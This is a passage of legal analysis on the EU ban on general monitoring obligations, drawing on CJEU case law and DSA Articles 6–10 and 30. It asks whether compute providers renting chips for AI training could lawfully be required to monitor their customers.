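Less than three months later, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the same reasoning to a host in *SABAM v Netlog* (2012). Netlog ran a social network where tens of millions of people a day kept diaries on their profiles and shared photos and video clips. SABAM complained that they were also using works from its catalogue, and in early 2009 it asked Netlog to pay a fee. That June, SABAM asked a court to order Netlog to immediately stop making the works available unlawfully, with a penalty of €1,000 for each day of delay.

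Netlog replied that such an order could force it to install a permanent filter for all its users at its own cost, and SABAM did not contradict this. The Court therefore assessed the filter that might follow from the order. Similarly, if a law required compute providers to make sure no customer trained an unlicensed model, a court could ask what they would have to do to comply, even if the law never used the word "monitor".

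The five features were the same as before, except that the filter would examine files on Netlog's servers instead of network traffic. Netlog would have to identify files likely to contain protected works, decide which of them users were making available unlawfully, and block those. The Court found that this would involve "almost all of the information thus stored" and all of Netlog's users, and held that it was general monitoring.

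In the Scarlet judgment, the Court referred to all communications. In Netlog, it added the word "almost", so a government can't make a filter lawful just by leaving a small share of the files unscanned.

The Charter reasoning is nearly identical too. The main difference is that the personal data came from users' profiles rather than their internet addresses.

Netlog was more like a cloud company than Scarlet was, because it stored files for its customers. But nobody disputed that Netlog was a host, so the Court did not have to define the limits of hosting. If a company rents out chips for a month of computation, its status as a host might be disputed.

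### Would a cheaper or temporary filter have passed?

In both cases the Court's formal answer forbids a filter that has all five features, so the Court did not strictly rule on a filter with only four. Its reasoning in the Scarlet case is a better guide to such filters, because it did not rely on every feature in both arguments.

| Feature of the filter | Used to find general monitoring? | Used in the fair balance? |
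|---|---|---|
| All communications | Yes | Yes |
| All customers | Yes | Only implicitly |
| Preventive | Yes | Yes |
| Solely at the provider's expense | No | Yes |
| Unlimited in time | No | Yes |

The order would probably still have required general monitoring under Article 15 if the filter had run for only a month, if it had cost little, or if the Belgian state had paid for it, because it would still have observed everyone's communications while it ran. Any of these changes would have given the order a better chance under the Charter. State funding, for example, would have removed Scarlet's best argument about the freedom to conduct a business, though its customers would have been no better off.

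There is some evidence the other way. In a 2021 case about YouTube and the file-hosting company Cyando, the Court summed up its two Belgian judgments. According to the summary, as Angelopoulos quotes it, Article 15 prohibits requiring a provider to introduce, "exclusively at its own expense", a screening system that involves "general and permanent monitoring" to prevent any future infringement. A lawyer defending a temporary, publicly funded filter would quote those words.

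The McFadden case of 2016 points back towards the stricter view. Someone had used an internet connection to share a single recording, and the Court wrote that monitoring all the information transmitted "must be excluded from the outset". It attached no condition about who would pay for the monitoring or how long it would last.

### What has to be specific

Legal scholars have argued more about what makes monitoring general than about money and time. Angelopoulos distinguishes two main readings. Under the first, monitoring is general if the provider has to watch all or most of the content it handles. Under the second, the provider can be required to watch everything, as long as it is looking for something specific enough, such as copies of one protected work. Supporters of the second reading disagree about whether a court must specify the target or a notice from the rightsholder is enough.

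Senftleben and Angelopoulos (2020), in *The Odyssey of the Prohibition on General Monitoring Obligations*, defend the first reading. They argue that people confuse monitoring specific content with monitoring *for* specific content. A duty to search everything on a platform is general, however precisely the law defines what the provider must find. A lawful duty therefore needs "double specificity", which means it must specify both the protected material and the likely infringers.

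The second reading has also had serious supporters. German courts have generally been willing to order filtering for infringements essentially similar to those already identified. Another Advocate General, Henrik Saugmandsgaard Øe, advised the Court that searching for content identical or similar to what a provider has been notified about need not be general monitoring if there are sufficient safeguards. Angelopoulos finds his analysis unconvincing, though she accepts that the Court has not settled the matter.

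If the ban applies to compute providers, the choice between these readings could decide whether a classification duty is lawful, because a FLOP threshold defines exactly what the provider must look for but doesn't narrow down which customers it must examine.

The two Belgian judgments fit the first reading better. SABAM wanted a filter only for its own catalogue, and the Court still objected to the amount of data that the provider would have to observe. But the catalogue would have kept growing as members wrote new music, and the provider would have had to decide for itself which uses were unlawful. A search for one text that a court had already declared illegal would have neither problem, and in 2019 the Court allowed such an order against Facebook.

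## Specific monitoring: what the Court has allowed

The E-Commerce Directive allows monitoring duties "in a specific case" but doesn't define the phrase. The Court of Justice has worked out its meaning case by case, often by accepting a narrow measure after rejecting a broad one. When the Court has upheld a monitoring duty, someone other than the provider had usually described what to look for, precisely enough that the provider did not have to judge what was legal. Some of the measures it has accepted only require the provider to know who its customers are, not to inspect their material.

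### Knowing who the customer is

L'Oréal v eBay, which the Court decided in July 2011, began with 17 items that individuals had listed on eBay. Two were counterfeits. L'Oréal objected to the other 15 because they were either testers and samples not meant for sale or products made for sale in North America, not Europe.

The Court did not let national courts make eBay monitor every customer's data. It also ruled out a permanent ban on selling any goods with L'Oréal's trade marks on the site, since many such sales are lawful. But if eBay didn't suspend a seller who had infringed a trade mark, a court could order it to do so to prevent that seller from infringing the same trade marks again. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar concluded from this that a monitoring duty has to concern the same kind of infringement, by the same customer, of the same rights. He repeated this rule in an opinion for the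 Court of Justice of the European Union in September 2025.

L'Oréal also had a more basic problem, which was that it couldn't sue a seller whose name it didn't know. The Court held that national courts may order a marketplace to make its sellers easier to identify. It acknowledged that data-protection law applies, but a person who infringes in the course of business, and not privately, must be clearly identifiable. (A customer renting thousands of AI chips will nearly always be acting in the course of business.)

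In the McFadden case of 2016, the Court went further on identification. Tobias McFadden, who ran a lighting and sound equipment shop near Munich, left the shop's Wi-Fi open to draw attention to the business. Someone used it to offer a recording online without permission, and Sony Music, which owned the rights, held McFadden responsible. A German court asked the Court whether it could order him to examine all traffic on the connection, shut it down or protect it with a password.

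Article 15 ruled out examining all the traffic. Shutting down the connection would have seriously infringed McFadden's freedom to conduct a business. The Court accepted the password, provided users had to reveal their identity to get it and so could not act anonymously. It thought a password would restrict McFadden and his users only slightly, and that Sony would have had no protection without one. Szpunar, who was also the Advocate General in this case, had advised against requiring a password. He thought registering users would burden businesses that offered Wi-Fi as a sideline, and he doubted that a password would do much to prevent infringement.

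The password would apply to everyone who used the Wi-Fi, including people who had done nothing wrong. The Court therefore accepted identity checks on all users, although it had refused monitoring of all traffic. The difference makes sense because a shop that asks for a name learns who is using its connection but not what they are reading or sending. Still, both cases followed an actual infringement, and neither involved a law requiring a whole industry to identify its customers in advance.

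### One insulting post and its copies

In April 2016 a Facebook user shared an article about the Austrian Greens' support for a minimum income for refugees. The user added a comment that insulted and defamed Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, who chaired the Greens in parliament. She asked Facebook to delete the comment and sued when it did not.

In December 2016 a Vienna court ordered Facebook to stop publishing photographs of her alongside the comment's assertions, whether word for word or with an equivalent meaning. Facebook blocked the original post in Austria. An appeal court upheld the ban on identical allegations but limited the ban on equivalent ones to posts that someone had brought to Facebook's attention. The Austrian Supreme Court then asked the Court whether Facebook could also be required to remove copies it didn't know about.

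In *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a national court could order Facebook to remove content identical to an illegal post, "irrespective of who requested the storage of that information". The "specific case" was a particular piece of information that a court had examined and declared illegal. Because posts spread quickly on a social network, there was a genuine risk that other users would share it again. The ruling went beyond the rule that Szpunar had drawn from the eBay case, since the duty no longer concerned only one customer.

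Equivalent posts were harder. If the order covered only exact copies, anyone could get round it by changing a word, and Glawischnig-Piesczek would have to keep going back to court. But if it covered anything with a similar meaning, Facebook would have to decide for itself what was defamatory. The Court allowed an order covering equivalent posts on three conditions:

- The message must remain essentially unchanged from the one that the court declared illegal.
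- The order must name specific elements to look for, such as the person's name and the circumstances of the original infringement.
- Any differences in wording must not require the host "to carry out an independent assessment".

The Court thought automated search tools could do the monitoring under these conditions. It added that EU law did not prevent such an order from applying worldwide, within the limits of international law.

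Szpunar had advised the Court to be more cautious. He would have allowed a search of everyone's posts for identical content, but a search for equivalent content only among the original author's posts.

The condition about independent assessment has become the most important of the three, and it is harder to meet than it looks. If a court rules that the sentence "Anna Berg is a corrupt traitor" is defamatory, software that searches for her name and the two insulting words will find the reworded accusation "Anna Berg is a traitor, and corrupt as well". It will also find the news report "A court has banned a post calling Anna Berg a corrupt traitor". A person or a program has to understand what each sentence means to tell them apart.

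Soon after the judgment, critics argued that human assessment would be necessary to interpret the message of a post, according to Reed Smith's *Monitoring online content* (2019). The Court had given this argument some support by saying that the illegality lay in the message and not in the use of particular words. IRIS, a newsletter of the European Audiovisual Observatory, reported that Facebook and digital-rights activists considered equivalent content "a vague concept" that might lead to severe restrictions on free expression.

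Even the rule on identical posts could affect a newspaper that quotes the insult when reporting on the case. The Court did not discuss this or mention the Charter in its reasoning.

### Is a search of everything ever specific?

To find unknown copies of one post, Facebook must compare that post with all the others it stores. Senftleben and Angelopoulos read Article 15 as treating a duty to find such copies as general monitoring for that reason, however narrow its target, and the Scarlet judgment supports their reading.

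Under the Facebook judgment, the order could cover copies posted by anyone, including copies that nobody had reported, and Facebook would have to search for those. This is hard to reconcile with the view of some people who welcomed the judgment, which IRIS also reported. They said it doesn't oblige hosts to search all content, only to take more responsibility for illegal material that someone has pointed out to them.

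A better defence is that the duty is not general just because the software will examine everything. In his 2025 opinion, Szpunar wrote that Article 15 does not rule out every duty to detect or screen material. He thought a court should consider several limits together, including what the provider has to find and how long it has to look. In his view, the music filters failed because they were permanent and aimed at any future infringement of a whole category of rights. Facebook, by contrast, had to find one message that a court had already assessed.

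This defence fits the purpose of the ban fairly well. A program that compares posts with a forbidden text, and keeps no record of those that don't match, does not burden the host with knowledge of everything its users store. The defence answers privacy concerns less well, because the program still processes every user's posts. That matters less for public comments on Facebook than it would for confidential files.

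### A duty written by the legislature

The Facebook order concerned one comment. Article 17 of the EU's copyright directive of 2019 imposes a standing duty on a whole class of companies, namely sites such as YouTube that give the public access to large amounts of copyright material uploaded by users. (The class excludes business-to-business cloud services.)

These sites are directly liable for infringing uploads unless they make their "best efforts" to get permission from rightsholders, keep specific protected works off the site, and take down works after a complaint and stop them from reappearing (Verfassungsblog, *How the Court of Justice saved Article 17 in C-401/19*). SCL's *Court of Justice dismisses Polish Government's action against Article 17* (2022) says that the sites must actively monitor what users upload to escape liability.

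Poland asked the Court to annul the preventive parts of this duty. It argued that sites would have to filter uploads automatically and that this would violate freedom of expression. In *Republic of Poland v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed with much of the argument. Large sites had no realistic alternative to automatic filters, so the law did restrict freedom of expression. But the Court upheld it because it came with safeguards:

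- Sites must not block lawful uploads. Keeping protected works off the site requires only best efforts, but leaving lawful uploads alone is a result that the site has to achieve.
- Users keep the right to quote, review and parody other people's work, and sites must tell them so.
- A site has to look for a work only after the rightsholder has supplied the relevant and necessary information about it.
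- Users can complain about a blocked upload, and a person must review the decision. They can also go to court or to an out-of-court body.
- Article 17 contains its own ban on general monitoring.

The Court concluded from that last safeguard, citing its Facebook judgment, that the law can't require a site to block material in advance if the site would have to assess the material independently to know whether it was unlawful. In some cases the rightsholder will have to notify the site first, with enough information for the site to recognise the infringement without a detailed legal examination.

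Article 17 looks rather like the Netlog filter, because it requires sites to check nearly all uploads against a list of protected works. The Court still upheld it, which suggests that a broad search is not always unlawful. But the Court was testing EU legislation against the Charter, not a national order against Article 15, and it did not explain exactly how the two results fit together.

The Court also repeated that a filter that does not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content is incompatible with freedom of expression, but it did not say how many mistakes are too many. Member states had to work out some of this themselves. They must balance fundamental rights when they turn Article 17 into national law, according to a summary by the law firm Wiggin.

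Germany's 2021 law presumes that certain non-commercial uses of short extracts are lawful, so that a site does not block them automatically. The limit is 15 seconds for film or sound and 160 characters for text, which software can measure even though it can't reliably recognise a parody. The extract must also make up less than half of the original work and appear alongside other material.

### Three questions to ask

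The Court has never set out a single test for specific monitoring. Three questions capture most of what separates the duties it has accepted from the ones it has rejected:

1. Has someone other than the provider defined the target in advance?
2. Can the provider find the target without judging whether it is lawful?
3. Does the duty leave lawful users alone?

In the Facebook case, a court defined what the provider had to look for, and under Article 17 rightsholders do. A requirement to look for "anything illegal" would be far too vague, because the provider would have to decide for itself what counted as illegal.

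Whether monitoring requires judgment has little to do with how sophisticated the technology is. Recognising a song from a few seconds of distorted sound is technically hard, but it requires no judgment about copyright law.

Leaving lawful users alone means, roughly, that the duty does not stop people from doing lawful things or make those things much harder. The duty can still affect them, since McFadden's customers would have had to give their names and Facebook's software examines innocent posts along with the others. This requirement comes more from the Charter than from Article 15, which is why it features heavily in the Polish case and hardly at all in the Facebook one.

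The answers to all three questions counted against Scarlet's filter. A duty for which the answers are favourable is probably specific, but it can still be unlawful for another reason, such as excessive cost to the provider. Szpunar would also give weight to how long the monitoring lasts.

### An easy case: police checks on the road

Coyote System is a French company whose navigation service lets drivers press an icon to report what they see on the road, then passes the report on to others. French law allows the authorities to forbid such services from relaying reports about a particular roadside check, such as one where the police are looking for a wanted person. Each ban covers a limited area and lasts no more than 12 hours.

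Coyote argued that it would have to monitor all its users' messages to comply. Judged by the three questions, the duty still seems specific. The authorities define the target by place and time, and software can compare each report with those details without anyone reading it. Drivers can't share or see reports of that one check for a few hours, but they can use the rest of the service.

Coyote pointed out that French law exempts some kinds of message from the ban, and said it would have to read messages to know which ones it could still relay. Szpunar was not persuaded, because the company had not explained why software couldn't sort them.

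The Court ruled in June 2026 that Article 15 did not prevent the ban, even if Coyote was a host. The reason, according to ACA-Europe's *Monthly case law digest June 2026* (2026), was that the ban covered such closely defined information that Coyote could apparently block it automatically without learning the content of the messages. The Court left the French judges to decide whether Coyote was a host, which depended on how much control it had over the reports. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Information society services* (2026), confirms that France may impose such a ban for reasons of public policy, security or safety, even on a host that is exempt from liability.

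The ruling goes beyond the Facebook case by allowing an administrative authority, not only a court, to define what a provider must look for. A court had already declared the comment about Glawischnig-Piesczek illegal, but a driver's report of a police check was legal until the authorities told Coyote not to relay it.

The ruling also weakens the objection about searching everything. Coyote's software has to check whether each incoming report falls under a ban, and the Court's 15-judge Grand Chamber did not treat this as general monitoring.

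### A hard case: fake perfume

Suppose a court orders an online marketplace to keep out counterfeit bottles of one brand of perfume. The court has at least partly defined the target for the marketplace by choosing the brand. But a good fake looks genuine in a photograph, so the marketplace would have to investigate where each bottle came from. If it blocked every doubtful listing instead, it would shut out people lawfully reselling genuine bottles. The duty fails because it requires the marketplace to exercise judgment, and probably also because of its effect on lawful users.

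The court could instead tell the marketplace to block anyone who offers more than 50 bottles at less than half the shop price. Software can apply that rule without any judgment, but lawful users would be worse off than under a less precise rule, because this one targets something that often accompanies counterfeits rather than the counterfeits themselves. It would block a shop that was clearing old stock and miss a forger who sold ten bottles at a time.

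It would help if, after a match, the marketplace asked the seller for an invoice instead of blocking the listings. The shop could then show its paperwork and keep selling. But a dishonest seller could forge an invoice, and someone would have to judge whether it was real.

In the Facebook and Coyote cases, the target was what the court or authority wanted to stop. Neither ruling settles whether a target still counts as specific when it is only a warning sign of something else, as a FLOP threshold would be for dangerous AI training.

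## How the ban passed into the Digital Services Act, and its limits

The judgments on music filters, the Facebook post and French roadside checks all interpret Article 15 of the E-Commerce Directive. The Digital Services Act replaced that article with its own Article 8, whose wording is so similar that the old judgments almost certainly still apply. Article 8 reaches further than Article 15 did in some ways, but it has one large gap, which is that EU lawmakers can override it.

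### One sentence, and two invented paragraphs

Article 8 of the Digital Services Act (European Union, 2022) is a single sentence that carries over both prohibitions from Article 15, on general monitoring and on actively looking for signs of illegal activity.

At least one unofficial website adds two paragraphs to the article, *No general monitoring or active fact-finding obligations*, that do not appear in the Official Journal. One exempts duties to monitor "a specific item of information", and the other protects voluntary detection. The exception for specific monitoring comes from the word "general" and from recital 30, not from an express provision in the binding text. A recital only helps courts interpret a law.

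The official wording of Article 8 is slightly ambiguous. Article 15 used the words "general obligation" twice, once for monitoring and once for seeking out illegal activity. Article 8 uses them only once, so someone could argue that it bans every duty to look for illegal activity, even on one suspect's account. Recital 30 of the final text from the Council of the European Union (2022) counts against that reading, because it refers to a "general active fact-finding obligation".

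### Who has to obey it

The ban in Article 15 was part of a directive and was addressed to member states. A provider generally can't rely directly on a directive against another private party, such as a music-rights society, and must instead ask the court to interpret national law in line with it. Article 8 is part of a regulation, so a provider can rely on it directly in any national court, against a government or a private company.

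The new sentence also doesn't mention member states. It states only that no such obligation "shall be imposed on those providers", which is broad enough to cover the European Commission when it enforces the Digital Services Act against large platforms.

Article 8 has no equivalent of Article 15's second paragraph, on reporting illegal activities and identifying customers, but other parts of the Act have similar rules. Under Article 18, for example, a host that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must tell the authorities, though it doesn't have to look for such information.

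### Monitoring "de facto"

Under recital 30, providers should not be subject to a general monitoring obligation, "neither de jure, nor de facto" (neither in law nor in practice). This is consistent with the Netlog judgment, in which the Court considered the filter an order would have required, not just the order's wording.

Incentives are harder to judge than orders. A government could give public contracts only to cloud companies that monitor AI training, or offer a tax break for doing so. A small company could ignore the tax break, but a company that depends on public contracts might have no real choice but to monitor. Recital 30 gives no test for when an incentive becomes an obligation.

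The recital does not affect obligations to monitor in specific cases, as the old directive did not, but it has no counterpart to the directive's recital 48 on detecting illegal activities. It ends by stating that nothing in the Digital Services Act should be read as a general obligation to take "proactive measures" against illegal content. That sentence governs only how to read the Act, so it wouldn't stop a different EU law from requiring such measures.

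### Providers that choose to look

Article 8 restricts obligations to monitor, so a provider may still monitor voluntarily if other laws allow it. The old rules gave hosts a reason not to monitor, since anything they found could end their exemption from liability.

Article 7 partly fixes this. A provider doesn't lose the exemption "solely because" it investigates illegal content voluntarily, in good faith and diligently, or because it takes steps to comply with the law. Under Recital 26, good faith includes acting proportionately and without discrimination, and providers using automated tools should take reasonable measures to minimize errors.

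The protection ends once the provider finds something illegal, because Article 6 keeps the old rule that a host must act quickly on what it knows. Article 7 also doesn't authorise anyone to read confidential data, so a compute provider that examined its customers' workloads would still have to comply with data-protection law and its own contracts.

### Orders about one file or one customer

Articles 9 and 10 set conditions for two kinds of official order, but the power to issue those orders has to come from national law or another EU law.

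An order under Article 9 concerns "one or more specific items of illegal content". The authority must explain why the content is illegal and give the provider enough information to find it, such as an exact web address. A judge could use such an order to make a cloud company delete a stolen copy of an AI model from a particular account. The provider must tell the authority what it did and must normally tell the customer too, although criminal investigators can delay notice to the customer.

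Article 10 applies to orders for information about specific customers. Such an order may only cover information that the provider has "already collected for the purposes of providing the service". An authority investigating one AI company could therefore ask a compute provider how many chips the company had rented and for how long, because the provider needs those figures for its invoices. An order to install new sensors and find out what the chips were doing would go beyond Article 10.

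According to recital 37, Article 10 does not cover orders about groups of customers whom the authority hasn't identified, or orders for aggregate statistics. So it wouldn't cover a demand for a list of every customer above 10^25 FLOP. Such a demand could still be lawful, but it would need a legal basis elsewhere and would have to comply with Article 8.

### Marketplaces already check their traders

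The Digital Services Act requires one industry, online marketplaces, to verify its business customers. Under Article 30, a marketplace that lets consumers buy from traders must collect each trader's contact details, identity document, payment account details and trade register entry before the trader can sell anything. The trader must also certify that it will only offer lawful products.

The marketplace must make its "best efforts" to check that this information is reliable, using free official databases or asking for supporting documents. It must suspend any trader that doesn't correct false or incomplete details. Traders can complain about a suspension. The marketplace keeps the details for six months after the contract ends and then deletes them, and it may disclose them to others only where the law requires it. Most micro and small marketplaces are exempt.

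Article 30 answers a question that the McFadden judgment left open, whether an identity duty can apply before any infringement. The password requirement in McFadden followed an actual infringement, but Article 30 applies to every trader in advance, including those under no suspicion. Lawmakers put it in the same regulation as Article 8, so they evidently saw no contradiction between the two. Article 30 doesn't apply to a company that rents out its own chips, and unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, it doesn't require information about beneficial owners. Still, it is good evidence that an identity duty is not general monitoring.

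Article 31 goes a little further. It requires marketplaces to make reasonable efforts to check a random sample of products against official databases of goods that authorities have already identified as illegal.

### A later EU law can make an exception

All EU regulations have the same rank, so a provider couldn't use Article 8 of the Digital Services Act to defeat a new regulation that clearly required compute providers to monitor every customer. Courts would normally apply the newer and more specialised law. The Act also gives way to other EU laws, because Article 2(4) makes it "without prejudice" to rules on copyright, terrorist content online and data protection, among others.

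Lawmakers would have to make plain that they intended to override the ban, because courts try to read two EU laws consistently where they can. A vague duty to "prevent dangerous training" would probably not be enough. Article 2(5) of the AI Act leaves untouched the chapter of the Digital Services Act that contains Article 8, so the Commission can't easily claim that the AI Act already allows general monitoring of compute customers.

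An explicit exception would still have to comply with the Charter. A long-running dispute over private messages shows how much difficulty that can cause.

### Four years of argument over private messages

In May 2022 the Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse material. Opponents call the proposal "Chat Control". Its central tool was the *detection order*, by which a court or independent authority would require a particular service to search for abuse images or for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online intending to abuse them sexually. According to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026), the first draft covered end-to-end encrypted messages, which normally only the sender and recipient can read. Software on the user's own phone would have checked them before encryption.

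A detection order names a service, but it could make that service search everyone's messages, including those of people with no connection to any crime. In an April 2023 opinion that soon leaked, the Legal Service of the Council (the body that represents national governments) warned that this could amount to general and indiscriminate access to private communications. The lawyers based their objection on the Charter and saw a serious risk that the orders would compromise the essence of the right to privacy, the core that no law may take away.

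The European Parliament and the Council both retreated from the draft. Parliament decided in 2023 that detection orders should need a judge's approval, apply for a limited time and be a last resort. In November 2025 the Council adopted a position that dropped the explicit duty to scan all private messages and relied on voluntary scanning instead. *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a critical article that described this as indirect pressure, because services would do better or worse depending on whether they agreed to scan. If that description is right, it is the kind of "de facto" obligation that recital 30 warns against.

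According to Meister's June article *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (2026), the Council wanted to let services voluntarily scan all users, while Parliament wanted to require them to scan suspects. The Council's option affects far more people, but Article 8 barely restricts it as long as it is truly voluntary. Parliament's option is compulsory, but much closer to what the Court has called specific.

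By late November 2026, negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted content, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community. It describes a German diplomatic cable of 18 November in which at least nine governments wanted services to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wanted to allow searches only for known images, among specific users and with prior approval.

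Supporters of broader scanning gave practical reasons. Spain's representative reported that Spanish organisations had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok, and the Commission's representative said legal uncertainty kept some providers from searching at scale. Among opponents, Markéta Gregorová, the Greens' negotiator in Parliament, told Rudl that any text allowing mass surveillance would be unlawful and fail in court. Breyer (2026), a campaigner and former MEP, reported in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists had urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning.

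Negotiators had still not reached an agreement by 2 December 2026, when the governments' ambassadors met to discuss the file, and had scheduled another round for 8 December. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reported that the final text might combine permanent voluntary scanning with wider detection orders. The German Bar Association warned that a new proposal from the Irish presidency of the Council would remove the voluntary scheme's explicit protection for encryption. If the talks fail, an interim regulation from July 2026 will let services keep scanning unencrypted messages voluntarily until 3 April 2028.

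A law on AI training might meet less resistance, since chip rental records are far less private than a family's messages. But a duty to inspect customers' files would raise more of the same problems, because providers would have to read confidential material from customers nobody suspected.

### Russmedia and the false advertisement

In August 2018 an unknown person placed an advertisement on publi24.ro, a Romanian marketplace run by Russmedia Digital. The advertisement falsely claimed that a woman offered sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

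Russmedia seemed to have met the rules for hosts, because it had acted quickly once it knew. The woman sued under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court treated Russmedia as a host and ruled in its favour. A higher court then asked the Court of Justice which set of rules applied.

The GDPR and the E-Commerce Directive each seemed to give precedence to the other. Under Article 2(4) of the GDPR, the regulation doesn't affect the directive (heise, *The Russmedia ruling of the ECJ*), but Article 1 of the directive excludes questions of data protection (Mondaq, *Toward a Two-Tier Liability Regime for Online Platforms*).

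On 2 December 2025 the Court's Grand Chamber decided in favour of the GDPR. Its reasoning went roughly like this:

1. A statement about someone's sex life is sensitive personal data under the GDPR, even if it is false.
2. Russmedia could be a "controller" of that data, meaning someone who decides why and how to use it. Korpisaari (2026), in *The CJEU’s Russmedia Judgment*, notes that it shared this role with the person who posted the advertisement.
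3. As a controller, Russmedia had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them. It also had to check whether the advertiser was the person described. If not, it had to refuse the advertisement unless that person had explicitly consented or another exception applied.
4. It also had to take security measures to stop other sites from copying such advertisements unlawfully.
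5. Russmedia could not escape these duties by relying on the exemptions for hosts or on Article 15. The Court added that the duties were not general monitoring in any case.

The last point is hard to reconcile with the Scarlet judgment. A marketplace can't find the advertisements that contain sensitive data without checking all of them, just as Scarlet couldn't pick out file-sharing traffic without examining everything on its network. The cases do differ, because the Court treated the checks as part of Russmedia's own responsibility for data it was publishing, but the checks look much the same as those in Scarlet.

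### How far the ruling reaches

Critics read the judgment broadly. The Verfassungsblog essay *A General Obligation to Monitor* (2025) argues that the Court is demanding "a comprehensive monitoring system" for public communication online, apparently without realising it. Keller's *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* (2026) argues that the GDPR may now displace key parts of the Digital Services Act and give platforms reason to remove far more lawful speech. A site that risks liability for publishing an advertisement but loses little by rejecting one will tend to reject doubtful ones.

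An analysis on LexBlog warns against overstating the judgment's value as a precedent, stressing that a clause in Russmedia's terms gave it considerable freedom to exploit what its users posted. Fitzgerald, also writing on Verfassungsblog (2025), calls the clause "probably innocuous" and sees no evidence that Russmedia had anything to do with the copies on other sites. If the clause is ordinary, the ruling could cover a great many websites.

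The broad reading matters less for compute providers than for social networks, because a company that rents out chips usually handles personal data on its customers' behalf and doesn't publish it. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) distinguishes platforms like Russmedia from companies with a "neutral and technical role", which are "processors" and still have to keep the data secure.

Russmedia was also a case under the old directive, although Taylor Wessing treats its reasoning as applying equally to Article 8. A government couldn't easily extend that reasoning to AI safety, because the Court relied on a specific exclusion for data protection, and neither the old directive nor Article 2(4) of the Digital Services Act contains a similar one for dangerous AI training.

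## Whether the ban covers the monitoring of AI training

No court or published legal analysis appears to have applied Article 8 of the Digital Services Act to rented AI chips. The closest academic work concerns companies that sell access to finished AI models. The Act's wording and the judgments on music filters, insults and police checks are reasonably reliable sources, but applying them to a training run is inference. The least certain inferences are that renting out chips counts as hosting and that measurements of a chip's activity don't count as the customer's information.

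### Is renting out chips a form of hosting?

The Act covers services that transmit, cache or host information, and only hosting comes close to what a compute provider does. Recital 29, in the text the European Parliament adopted, gives cloud computing as an example of hosting, as does *Hosting services*, guidance from the Finnish regulator Traficom. *The DSA's Scope Briefly Explained* (Husovec, 2023) names Amazon's cloud business, AWS, as a typical "mere hosting" service, one that stores other people's information without distributing it to the public.

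The definition of hosting makes it unclear whether the ban covers AI training. Article 6, reproduced in Prighter's *Liability of Providers of Intermediary Services*, describes hosting as a service that "consists of the storage of information provided by a recipient", but an AI developer renting 10,000 chips is mainly paying for computation rather than storage. Calling the service "cloud" doesn't settle whether it is hosting, because under recital 29 the classification depends "solely" on what the service technically does, assessed case by case.

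A government could make a better argument from Recital 6. Under that recital, the Act doesn't affect legal requirements for a service that is not an intermediary service, even if an intermediary service forms an integral part of it. Husovec notes that, similarly, some ride-hailing apps fall outside the Act because EU law classes them as transport services. A government could argue that storing a customer's files is likewise an integral part of running their training, which is not an intermediary service.

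This argument probably fails for an ordinary cloud service. Recital 13 refers to "storage and computing services" and to information "stored or processed", and it describes cloud companies as hosting the applications that run on their services, so lawmakers evidently knew that clouds process data as well as store it. Training also depends on storage throughout. The provider's disks hold the data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the half-trained model that the customer saves in case of a crash. The law firm Freshfields considers a feature that lets online sellers upload and analyse their sales data "likely a hosting service", even though that feature also combines storage with processing.

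Another objection is that hosting implies an audience, but the Act's definition requires only storage. In *Study on redefining 'hosting' under article 14 of the e-Commerce Directive*, a report for the Dutch government, Batura, Peeters and colleagues (2020) found that opinions differed on whether cloud services were hosting at all. They proposed a new definition, which would also require a host to provide the stored content to audiences that the customer selects. The Act kept the older definition instead. A developer training a model in private has no obvious audience. However, Batura and colleagues accepted that the person receiving the content could be the customer who supplied it, so a developer downloading its finished model would be its own audience.

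Their study also describes how courts had come to use "hosting" as a catch-all for services that neither transmit nor cache, a practice that favours the compute provider.

### Virtual machines, bare machines and private data centres

Suppose a developer uploads its training data to a cloud company's disks, rents virtual machines and saves a checkpoint every hour. The company is almost certainly a host for those files. Whether the protection extends to the computation is less certain, but it would be hard to separate the two when the machines are constantly reading the files. Husovec argues that the Act attaches to a technical activity and not to a whole company, and that activities which can't be separated fall under the same rules. (He was discussing platforms such as Google Maps, so applying this to compute is an analogy.)

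A lease of bare machines is a harder case because the customer controls the disks, and the provider may have no way to read them. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that people often compare infrastructure services to renting a computer. A company that rents out an ordinary computer isn't responsible under data-protection law for the personal data its customer processes on it. But an infrastructure cloud provider counts as a "data processor", with legal duties of its own, even when the customer does all the processing.

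That is a different body of law, but it shows that EU rules don't always follow the rental analogy. If the provider owns the disks and customers reach them over the internet, a court could well classify the service as hosting. The argument for hosting is weaker if customers bring their own machines and rent only floor space and electricity, because the provider then looks more like a landlord. Even so, Conventus Law, a legal publication, groups data-centre operators with hosting providers.

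Article 8 clearly does not protect a laboratory that trains its own model in its own data centre from a duty to monitor and report that training. The Act applies to services that a company normally provides for payment, at a distance and at a recipient's request, and this training has no recipient.

A company could complicate this by putting its chips in one subsidiary and its researchers in another, so that the second is formally a customer of the first. But the hosting exemption doesn't apply when the customer acts under the provider's authority or control, and a court would probably be suspicious of an arrangement that existed mainly to create an intermediary.

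### A host has to stay neutral

To count as a host, a company that stores files must also play a neutral role. In its Coyote judgment of June 2026, on reports of police checks, the Court confirmed this and described the role as "merely technical, automatic and passive". According to ACA-Europe, a company loses its status as a host if it knows about or controls the information. The ban on general monitoring then no longer applies to it. Matheson's *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms* concludes that the ban is not "a free-standing protection available to every online platform".

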